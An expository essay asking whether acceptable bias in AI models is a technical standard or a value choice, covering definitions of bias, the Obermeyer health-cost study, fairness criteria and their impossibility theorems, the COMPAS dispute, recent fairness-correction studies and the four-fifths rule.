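# Is acceptable bias in AI models a technical standard or a value choice?

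## What counts as bias, and who can set it

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a systematic lean in its output towards some people, answers or opinions and away from others. Concern about it grew as banks, courts, employers and hospitals began using software that scores people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) lists some earlier findings, including that advertisements for highly paid jobs reached women less often and that face-recognition systems worked worse on women and on Black people. Since then, people have also worried about whose opinions and whose account of events chatbots pass on.

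Nearly everyone agrees that some bias is harmful, but people disagree about how to identify it. Some hold that a technical test can separate acceptable from unacceptable bias, much as a crash test separates safe cars from unsafe ones. Others reply that every such test rests on a standard somebody chose, and that the choice depends on values that differ between societies.

Several parties could decide what counts as acceptable bias. The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market (some US laws say "developer"). The deployer, such as a bank, a city or a company with a chatbot on its website, uses it on or for people. The user is the person who types the question. Someone whom a bank scores need not be a user and may never learn that the score exists.

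### One word, three meanings

People disagree about acceptable bias partly because they use the word differently. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) points out that computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists often mean different things by "bias". At least three meanings are in regular use.

In statistics, bias is systematic error against a known truth. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, unlike one whose errors are random. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of a transcription program built for courtrooms that wrongly transcribes ordinary words as legal terms. Anyone with the recording can check the transcript for these errors.

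Waters and Honenberger themselves prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's much wider definition of bias as any "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A coin that lands heads too often is biased in this sense, and so is a cancer model that raises more false alarms about prostate cancer among men than among women, though nobody objects to the model's bias. Some asymmetry is necessary. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes biases as the assumptions that let a mind or a machine settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is why a shaded circle on a flat page looks like a bump. A model without any such assumptions could not generalise from its data, so almost every model is biased in this sense.

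In everyday use, bias means wrongful disadvantage, so people who speak of racial bias are making a complaint. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, say the wrong lies in sorting people by characteristics that are irrelevant to the decision, such as gender in hiring. They add that equal treatment can also be unfair. For example, a single school curriculum designed from data on every child in the world would still fail many disabled children. Their test is sensible, but it depends on which characteristics are relevant, and people disagree about that.

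### A loan algorithm that predicts correctly

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), an article in the journal *Bioethics*, describes a case in which a bank's loan algorithm is biased in some of these senses but not others. The algorithm approves members of an ethnic minority less often than members of the majority, which adds to the wealth gap between them. The disparity disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on those measures because they have faced discrimination in education, housing and work, and as a result they really are less likely to repay.

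The algorithm is not biased in the sense of making errors, since it accurately assesses the chance of repayment. Whether it is biased in the sense of asymmetry depends on who is compared, because approval rates differ between the groups overall but are the same for applicants with equal finances. It is harder to say whether the algorithm wrongs anyone, and people who accept the same figures can disagree about it. One line of egalitarian thought, which *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) extends, holds that the fairness of a distribution depends partly on what caused the inequality, and here the cause is injustice. The banker can reply that the bank did not cause that injustice, and that a loan someone cannot repay does them no good.

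Real lending shows a similar pattern. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential US records from 2018 and 2019, when lenders turned down about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were on average over 40 points lower. Controlling for credit score, debt, loan size relative to home value, and the recommendations of underwriting software that cannot use race shrank the gap to about 2 percentage points. Further tests suggested that risk factors missing from the data explained some of the remaining gap. A comparable study from the 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

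Bhutta and colleagues use "discrimination" to mean that lenders treat applicants with identical observed risk differently because of race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that differences in risk can stem partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. Controlling for credit history means accepting it as a fair reason to refuse a loan, which someone who sees it as a record of past injustice will not do.

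In other cases the controls make no difference. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Bowen, Price and colleagues altered the race and credit score on real loan applications and asked language models for a recommendation. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Few people would defend that on any theory of fairness. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that even libertarians, who would let the law do very little about private discrimination, are committed to calling such a system biased.

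Calling an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign means demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose trained staff catch 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease, while an algorithm catches 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Everybody gains, but the gap between the groups widens. A strict egalitarian would object to that gap, whereas someone who cares only that each patient gets good enough care would not. If the algorithm caught only 89% in the first group, less than staff already catch, every reasonable theory would condemn its use on that group. The paper would reserve the public charge of bias for cases like this second one.

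This is a serious attempt to find a standard that people with different values can share, but it favors the algorithm's owner. Where reasonable people disagree, the most permissive theory applies and the owner carries on as before. Somebody also has to decide which theories are reasonable.

### Systems that score people and systems that produce text

The loan algorithm gives each applicant a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off. Most of what a tester can measure about such systems fits in a small table. For example, a hypothetical bank flags the applicants its model expects to default.

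| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Would repay | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses (60 of 200, or 30%). Precision is the share of flagged people who actually have the outcome (140 of 220, or about 64%).

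A false positive here hurts a reliable borrower, who gets no loan, while a false negative costs the bank money. A tester can draw up the table for each group and compare the rates, but the arithmetic does not determine which rates ought to match, and in many cases no system can make them all match at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that an algorithm can succeed at its prediction task and still leave it unclear what would make it fair. Even in hospital prediction, where outcomes are comparatively easy to observe, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routine checks of bias.

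Much of the text that a chatbot or other language model produces has no row in such a table, though some does. The number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" has a right answer, so a tester can count errors. A language model that recommends mortgage decisions is, for that purpose, a scoring system. But a chatbot that discusses whether a country should raise its retirement age cannot produce a false positive, because the table would have no correct answer to compare its text with. Waters and Honenberger mention models that associate "doctor" more closely with "male" than with "female", and models whose mostly English training text may give them an individualist, pro-Western outlook. A researcher can measure both leans, but must say what the correct association or outlook would be before calling either an error.

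### Where behaviour is set, and by whom

A model's behaviour comes from a series of decisions, and different organisations take them.

| Point of control | What it fixes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whose records or writings the model learns from | Provider; sometimes a deployer that adds its own records |
| Prediction target | What a score stands for, such as cost, illness or default | Provider of a ready-made product; deployer of a system built to order |
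| Post-training | How a finished base model answers: tone, refusals, treatment of disputed topics | Provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message | Deployer, within the provider's rules |
| Filter | Which requests or answers a separate program blocks | Provider, deployer or both |
| Cut-off | The score at which something happens to a person | Usually the deployer |

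The user controls only the wording of the request and whatever settings the product offers. A provider that runs its own chatbot is also the deployer, so one company controls nearly every row.

Early decisions are easy to overlook because they don't seem to be about fairness. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), asks organisations to examine how they turn a real problem into something a computer can predict. Nobody can directly observe whether someone is a "good employee", so a hiring system predicts performance reviews or sales. A policing system may predict arrests, and arrest records may be racially biased. The choice of possible actions also matters. A lender that considers only "approve" and "decline" may approve vulnerable people on terms they cannot sustain, and the problem won't show in its approval rate.

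Control over bias also depends on information about the model. A deployer that buys a finished model can quickly change the cut-off but often cannot see the training data. The ICO suggests that buyers ask for documents on the groups in the training data, any bias the provider has detected and any fairness tests it has run.

### The strongest case for a technical standard

The best evidence for the view that engineers can find and fix harmful bias is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers rarely see how such products work, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the prediction target and the patients' later health for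 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The hospital's programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

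The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, and it did so well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so using predicted cost to measure illness understated how sick Black patients were.

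The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, had done little to reduce the disparity. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

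The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a quota, an adjustment by race or a new statistical method.

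This finding makes it hard to argue that bias is entirely subjective. A defender of the technical view can say that the researchers made no value judgement when they took need as the right target, because the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs and they held it to that goal. The direction of the result was also the same across several measures of illness. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

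The stated goal could be read in more than one way, though. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The algorithm passed that test. An insurer that announced savings as its only aim could point to the same data and call its algorithm unbiased. Its critics would have to argue that extra care should go to the sickest, which is a claim about what health care is for. Even people who agree that need should decide who gets care must choose a measure of it, and the choice between avoidable cost and chronic conditions changes the Black share of the top group by more than five percentage points. A count of conditions treats each one as equally important. The repaired target combined health and cost, so somebody had to decide how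 much weight to give each.

### Two questions

"Is acceptable bias a technical standard or a value choice?" therefore contains two questions. The first is whether a technical standard exists that would settle the matter for everybody. The second is who should decide whatever no technical standard settles.

The technical view holds that harmful bias is a gap between what a system does and what it is for, which competent testers can measure and engineers can close. The opposing view holds that someone must choose the purpose, the comparison and the size of gap to tolerate before anyone can measure bias. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* takes a position in between, proposing that a system should be publicly called biased only if every reasonable theory of justice condemns it.

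The case for letting providers decide what bias is acceptable is that they control the data and the post-training, and can build one standard into every copy of a model. The case for deployers is that they know the setting, the people in it and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Those who favour states argue that only a legislature or a court has the authority to bind companies that would rather not comply. Those who favour the public want the people a system affects to have a say before anyone sets its target, and the ICO names citizens' juries and focus groups as ways to give them one.

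## Fairness formulas and why they conflict

A fairness criterion is a formula stating which quantity must be equal, between groups or between individuals, for a system to count as fair.

The simplest rule is that a system must not use race or sex. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this rule ineffective because other data often reveal the protected characteristic. Most criteria therefore apply to a system's results rather than its inputs.

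### The main criteria

In the fairness formulas, Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome being predicted, such as defaulting on a loan, and Y = 0 means that they do not. F = 1 means that the system flags them. S is their score, and G is their group, a or b. P(F = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system flags someone, given that they belong to group a.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

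P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the flags are correct. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This could happen without ill will if the bank had little data on the second group. They also point out that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

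Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people who turn out alike:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 0, this requires equal false positive rates across groups. When y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates, so the system must identify the same share of people who have the outcome in each group. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the desirable outcome. In lending, for example, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A perfect predictor always passes both tests. Giving each group its own cut-off can often make an imperfect predictor pass without retraining, but two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group.

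Calibration starts from the score and asks what happened afterwards:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

If 60% of the White defendants who score 7 are arrested again, the same must be true of the Black defendants who score 7. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a 7 corresponded to different rearrest rates in different groups, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race.

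Predictive parity applies the same idea to everyone above the cut-off and requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most flagged people in one group are just above the cut-off, and most in the other are far above it, a smaller share of the first group's flags will be correct.

All of these criteria compare groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead compare individuals, on the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly:

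D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each decision the system could make about x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the choice of the measure d one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also allow adjustments to the measure, such as the points some US admissions offices add to disadvantaged students' test scores. People who disagree about whether a poor credit history is a fair reason to refuse a loan will disagree about how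 far apart two applicants are, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova derived a simple identity that connects precision, error rates and base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. If TPR is the true positive rate, the system correctly flags TPR × pN people. With a precision of PPV (short for "positive predictive value"), each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

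FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged, including a human judge.

For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a system has a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both.

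| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system flags the same share of people with the outcome in each. But people without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in Group A as in Group B.

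Equalizing the false positive rates would create another disparity. Wrongly flagging another 120 people in Group B would raise its false positive rate to 20% but cut its precision to 50%. The system could instead lower Group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80%, but it would then catch only 100 of the 500 people there with the outcome, compared with 160 of 200 in Group B. Demographic parity would not help either. If the system had to flag 350 people in each group, at least 150 of the flags in Group B would be wrong, since only 200 people there have the outcome.

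Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off involved. No scoring method can meet all three of their conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is strict calibration within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have the outcome. The second is that the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the third is that it is also the same among people who don't.

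A short argument shows why. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and y that of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

So the total score wrongly given to people without the outcome must equal the total score withheld from people with it. If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

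### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool sold by Northpointe. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined the scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters looked for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and failures to appear in court. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for Black and White defendants.

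| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. Among people who were arrested again, White defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

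Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates, and that the relevant test was predictive parity, which COMPAS passed. It also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that, according to the company's own user guide, both medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. Counting only high scores increased the disparity, making Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as White ones to be misclassified.

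The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and found that Black and White defendants in the same risk category were rearrested at similar rates. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Flores and colleagues argued that the published standards for educational and psychological testing already contained a technical standard for bias, and that ProPublica had not applied it. Under their approach, a test is biased if it predicts differently for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not enough to show bias.

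Chouldechova's identity shows that both sides calculated correctly, and it shows how much of the gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, the White false positive rate would have been about 27%, still well below the 45% for Black defendants. The rest of the gap arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

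ProPublica also compared likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which it described as independent of base rates. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. ProPublica inferred that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But by its own figures, 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of higher-scoring White defendants. When base rates differ, equal precision requires unequal likelihood ratios, so the gap in ratios reflects the same conflict and is not separate evidence of bias.

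*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

The disparity's effect on people depends on how officials use the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone above the cut-off gets a longer sentence. If those sentences were a year longer, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than White defendants who would not reoffend. Other risk tools are used to decide who gets extra help, and a false positive may benefit the person in those cases.

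### From conflicting criteria to a value choice

Many people have concluded from these results that fairness cannot be a purely technical matter. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Several different criteria each capture something that fairness requires.
2. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can satisfy all of them.
3. In most important uses, base rates do differ and prediction is imperfect.
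4. Whoever builds or runs the system must therefore leave some requirement of fairness unmet.
5. Mathematics does not determine which one to give up. That depends on how bad each kind of error is, and for whom.
6. So choosing a criterion is a value choice.

The incompatibility is proven, and anyone can check whether base rates differ in a particular case. But no proof or dataset could show that each criterion captures something fairness requires. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this question, saying they do not mean to recommend how to handle conflicts between definitions. A value choice can still have better and worse answers, and nothing in the argument shows that the right answer differs between countries.

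### Do all the criteria matter?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden disputes the assumption that every criterion is a requirement of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each person holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It uses all the relevant information and ignores which room the person is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

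Suppose each room holds 100 people. In Room A, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In Room B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. On average, 50 coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the expected false positive rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and precision is 90% in Room A and 60% in Room B. If the algorithm is fair, neither equal error rates nor equal precision can be necessary for fairness. Of the main statistical criteria that compare groups, Hedden thinks only calibration within groups is a plausible requirement.

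Robert Long's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that equality between false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to doubt that these rates measure fairness is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If the Broward County police had also arrested about 1,640 Black residents who posed no risk, and COMPAS had rated them all low, the Black false positive rate would have dropped to the White level of 23%. COMPAS would then have counted as fairer by this measure, even though it treated everyone else exactly as before.

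In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman leans toward ProPublica's position. Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman therefore considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives more informative, since it reflects how a system trades off these two kinds of error. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among White defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as unfair in itself.

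This is a good reply to the coin case. Hedden stipulates that the labels on the coins are accurate, and nobody's past treatment affected which coin they got. A COMPAS score is an estimate based partly on a person's criminal record, which depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Someone can agree that unequal error rates are harmless in the coin case and still want them explained in Broward County.

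Calibration alone is also weak evidence that a score is fair. A bank could score every applicant by the average default rate of their neighbourhood. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same for both groups, the score would be calibrated. But the bank would turn away reliable borrowers because of where they live, when it could easily have checked their finances.

Hedden and Long have still weakened the argument from conflicting criteria. If fairness does not require equal false positive rates, the theorem no longer shows that anyone must give up something that matters. However, their case rests on moral argument, so testing COMPAS more thoroughly would not settle their disagreement with Hellman.

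### Is coming close good enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, which no real system achieves. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues argue that the conflict is much less serious in practice. They show mathematically, and with five real datasets, that many models can at the same time come within a small margin of equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

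Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two results are consistent because "nearly" can cover many ordinary cases. If base rates are 30% and 25%, and precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 8.6% and 6.7%. Many people would accept that difference. More accurate prediction also narrows the gap. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 20%, raising precision and the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would cut the false positive rates from 20% and 5% to 5% and 1.25%.

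This example also weakens the objection, because although the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to less than 4, people without the outcome in Group A are still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. When precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so greater accuracy does not change it. Someone has to decide whether to judge the system by the difference or the ratio, and how large a disparity to allow.

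The objection is strongest where predictions are accurate and groups have fairly similar base rates. COMPAS met neither condition. About four in ten of its flags were wrong, and the groups' base rates differed by 12 percentage points.

### Can better design remove the conflict?

The theorems take the predicted outcome, the measured base rates and the system's role as given. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that people often accept such things too readily. The paper is about the supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness, but much of its reasoning also applies to conflicts between fairness criteria.

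The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for what people care about, and poorer for some groups than for others. Fazelpour's main example is the hospital algorithm that used cost to measure illness. Choosing a better target there was more sensible than debating how much accuracy to give up. COMPAS has the same problem, because its base rates of 51% and 39% measure arrests rather than reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the recorded one, and the resulting conflict between fairness formulas is smaller too.

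Fazelpour also warns against judging a model apart from the people who use it. In one example, two types of case are equally common. One algorithm has an error rate of 0.5 on both types, a less accurate algorithm has rates of 0.45 and 0.65, and a human expert has rates of 0.75 and 0.45. If each case goes to either the expert or the algorithm, whichever is better at that type, the expert does better with the less accurate algorithm, because it makes fewer errors on the type where the expert is weak. Their combined error rate is 0.45, compared with 0.475 for the expert and the more accurate algorithm. Similarly, a system may be unfair even if its parts are fair, or fair even if its parts look unfair on their own.

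Effects over time also matter, because a bank that equalises approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay may damage their credit records and leave their group worse off.

These are good reasons not to assume that every trade-off is unavoidable. But redesign does not always remove the conflict, because a better measure of the outcome may still show different base rates. Redesign also involves new judgements about what to predict and what evidence to trust. Flores and colleagues say that differences in re-arrest describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", and the COMPAS data do not show how much each contributes.

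Hardt and colleagues proved that any test that uses only group, prediction and outcome will miss some important differences. Two situations can produce identical statistics through different causes, and people may reasonably think one fair and the other unfair. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know or assume something about how the data arose.

Fazelpour accepts that hard choices between values remain, but argues that they arise throughout the design of a system, so people who debate only fairness formulas will miss many of them. A deployer may still have to pick one criterion, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model.

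### Evidence from 2026

The theorems show that criteria must conflict under certain conditions, but not how often they lead to different verdicts on real systems, and there is little evidence on that. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of disagreement between fairness measures and reports high values for two face-recognition models. However, the groups it compares are people whose names begin with different letters. In the group results published for one model, accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates also all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index for these results is still about 0.9, mostly because a higher number is better for accuracy but worse for error rates. Reversing the accuracy scale lowers it to about 0.02.

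*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) provides better evidence. Narla measured the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds for 21 combinations of a model and a task, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health and education. Researchers commonly treat a demographic parity gap below 0.1 as acceptable. If the same limit is applied to equalised odds, the two measures agree on which of the 21 uncorrected models are acceptable, but they differ on the size of the gap. For one model predicting whether law students would pass the bar exam, the gap was 0.33 on one measure and 0.54 on the other. Narla did not compare precision between groups, so the study does not test the conflict at the centre of the COMPAS dispute.

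Narla also tested a correction based on the method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. When aimed at demographic parity, it reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. The correction can therefore make a nearly equal system less equal.

Some of the failures came from how the gap was measured. Narla compared the most and least favoured groups, however small, and the COMPAS test data included just one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this as a general weakness of audits that compare a single number with a fixed limit. Such audits raise false alarms about small groups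 and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size and allow an inconclusive result when there are too few people.

The accuracy lost through correction varied widely. On the law student data, correction reduced the demographic parity gap by 96% or 97% in three models, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in two of them and by only 1 in the third. Narrowing the gap probably wasn't the only reason accuracy fell, because the correction also changed what the models were optimised for. The original models used a standard cut-off, whereas the corrected ones were tuned to do equally well on people with and without the outcome.

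In Narla's consumer loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought that ration down to 0.97, almost exact parity, by raising predicted defaults from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group, twice the real default rate. A bank that relied on the corrected model would have passed a test of demographic parity while turning away far more poor borrowers than before.

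## Why a fairness threshold does not carry over from one place to another

No real system meets a fairness criterion exactly, so anyone who applies such a criterion also needs a threshold, the size of disparity above which a system counts as unfair. The same threshold can be too strict in one place and too lenient in another, though a single published number would suit companies that sell the same model in many markets. Some of the reasons are statistical and would remain even if everybody shared the same values.

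### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold comes from US employment law, in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). An employer calculates the selection rate for each race, sex and ethnic group, which is the share of that group's applicants it hires. If a group's rate is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. As a fairness formula, the rule is demographic parity with a margin.

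The guidelines do not treat 80% as a fixed limit. A smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. Failing the rule does not establish discrimination, but it does require the employer to show that its test predicts or measures job performance. If two tests do this about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

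The rule limits the ratio between two rates, whereas the usual demographic parity limit of 0.1, or ten percentage points, applies to the difference between them. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) name both as common thresholds in *I think this is fair*, but a model can pass one and fail the other.

| Highest selection rate | Other group's rate | Ratio | Gap | Four-fifths rule | Ten-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
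| 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 points | Fails | Passes |
| 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 10 points | Passes | Just passes |
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 15 points | Passes | Fails |

The four-fifths rule allows a gap between groups' selection rates of up to a fifth of the highest rate. That is 0.4 percentage points when the highest rate is 2%, and 12 points when it is 60%. The rule matches a fixed 10-point limit only when the highest rate is 50%.

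Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. In the first row, the employer hires 20 people from one group and 15 from the other. If both groups had the same chance of being hired, a gap at least that large would turn up about four times in ten. In the second row, the employer hires 600 and 500, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The rule therefore flags a five-person gap that may be an accident, but not a 100-person gap that almost certainly reflects a real disparity. A tester would need roughly 11,000 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first row's half-percentage-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Ferrara argues that audits should calculate the smallest disparity they can detect for each group.

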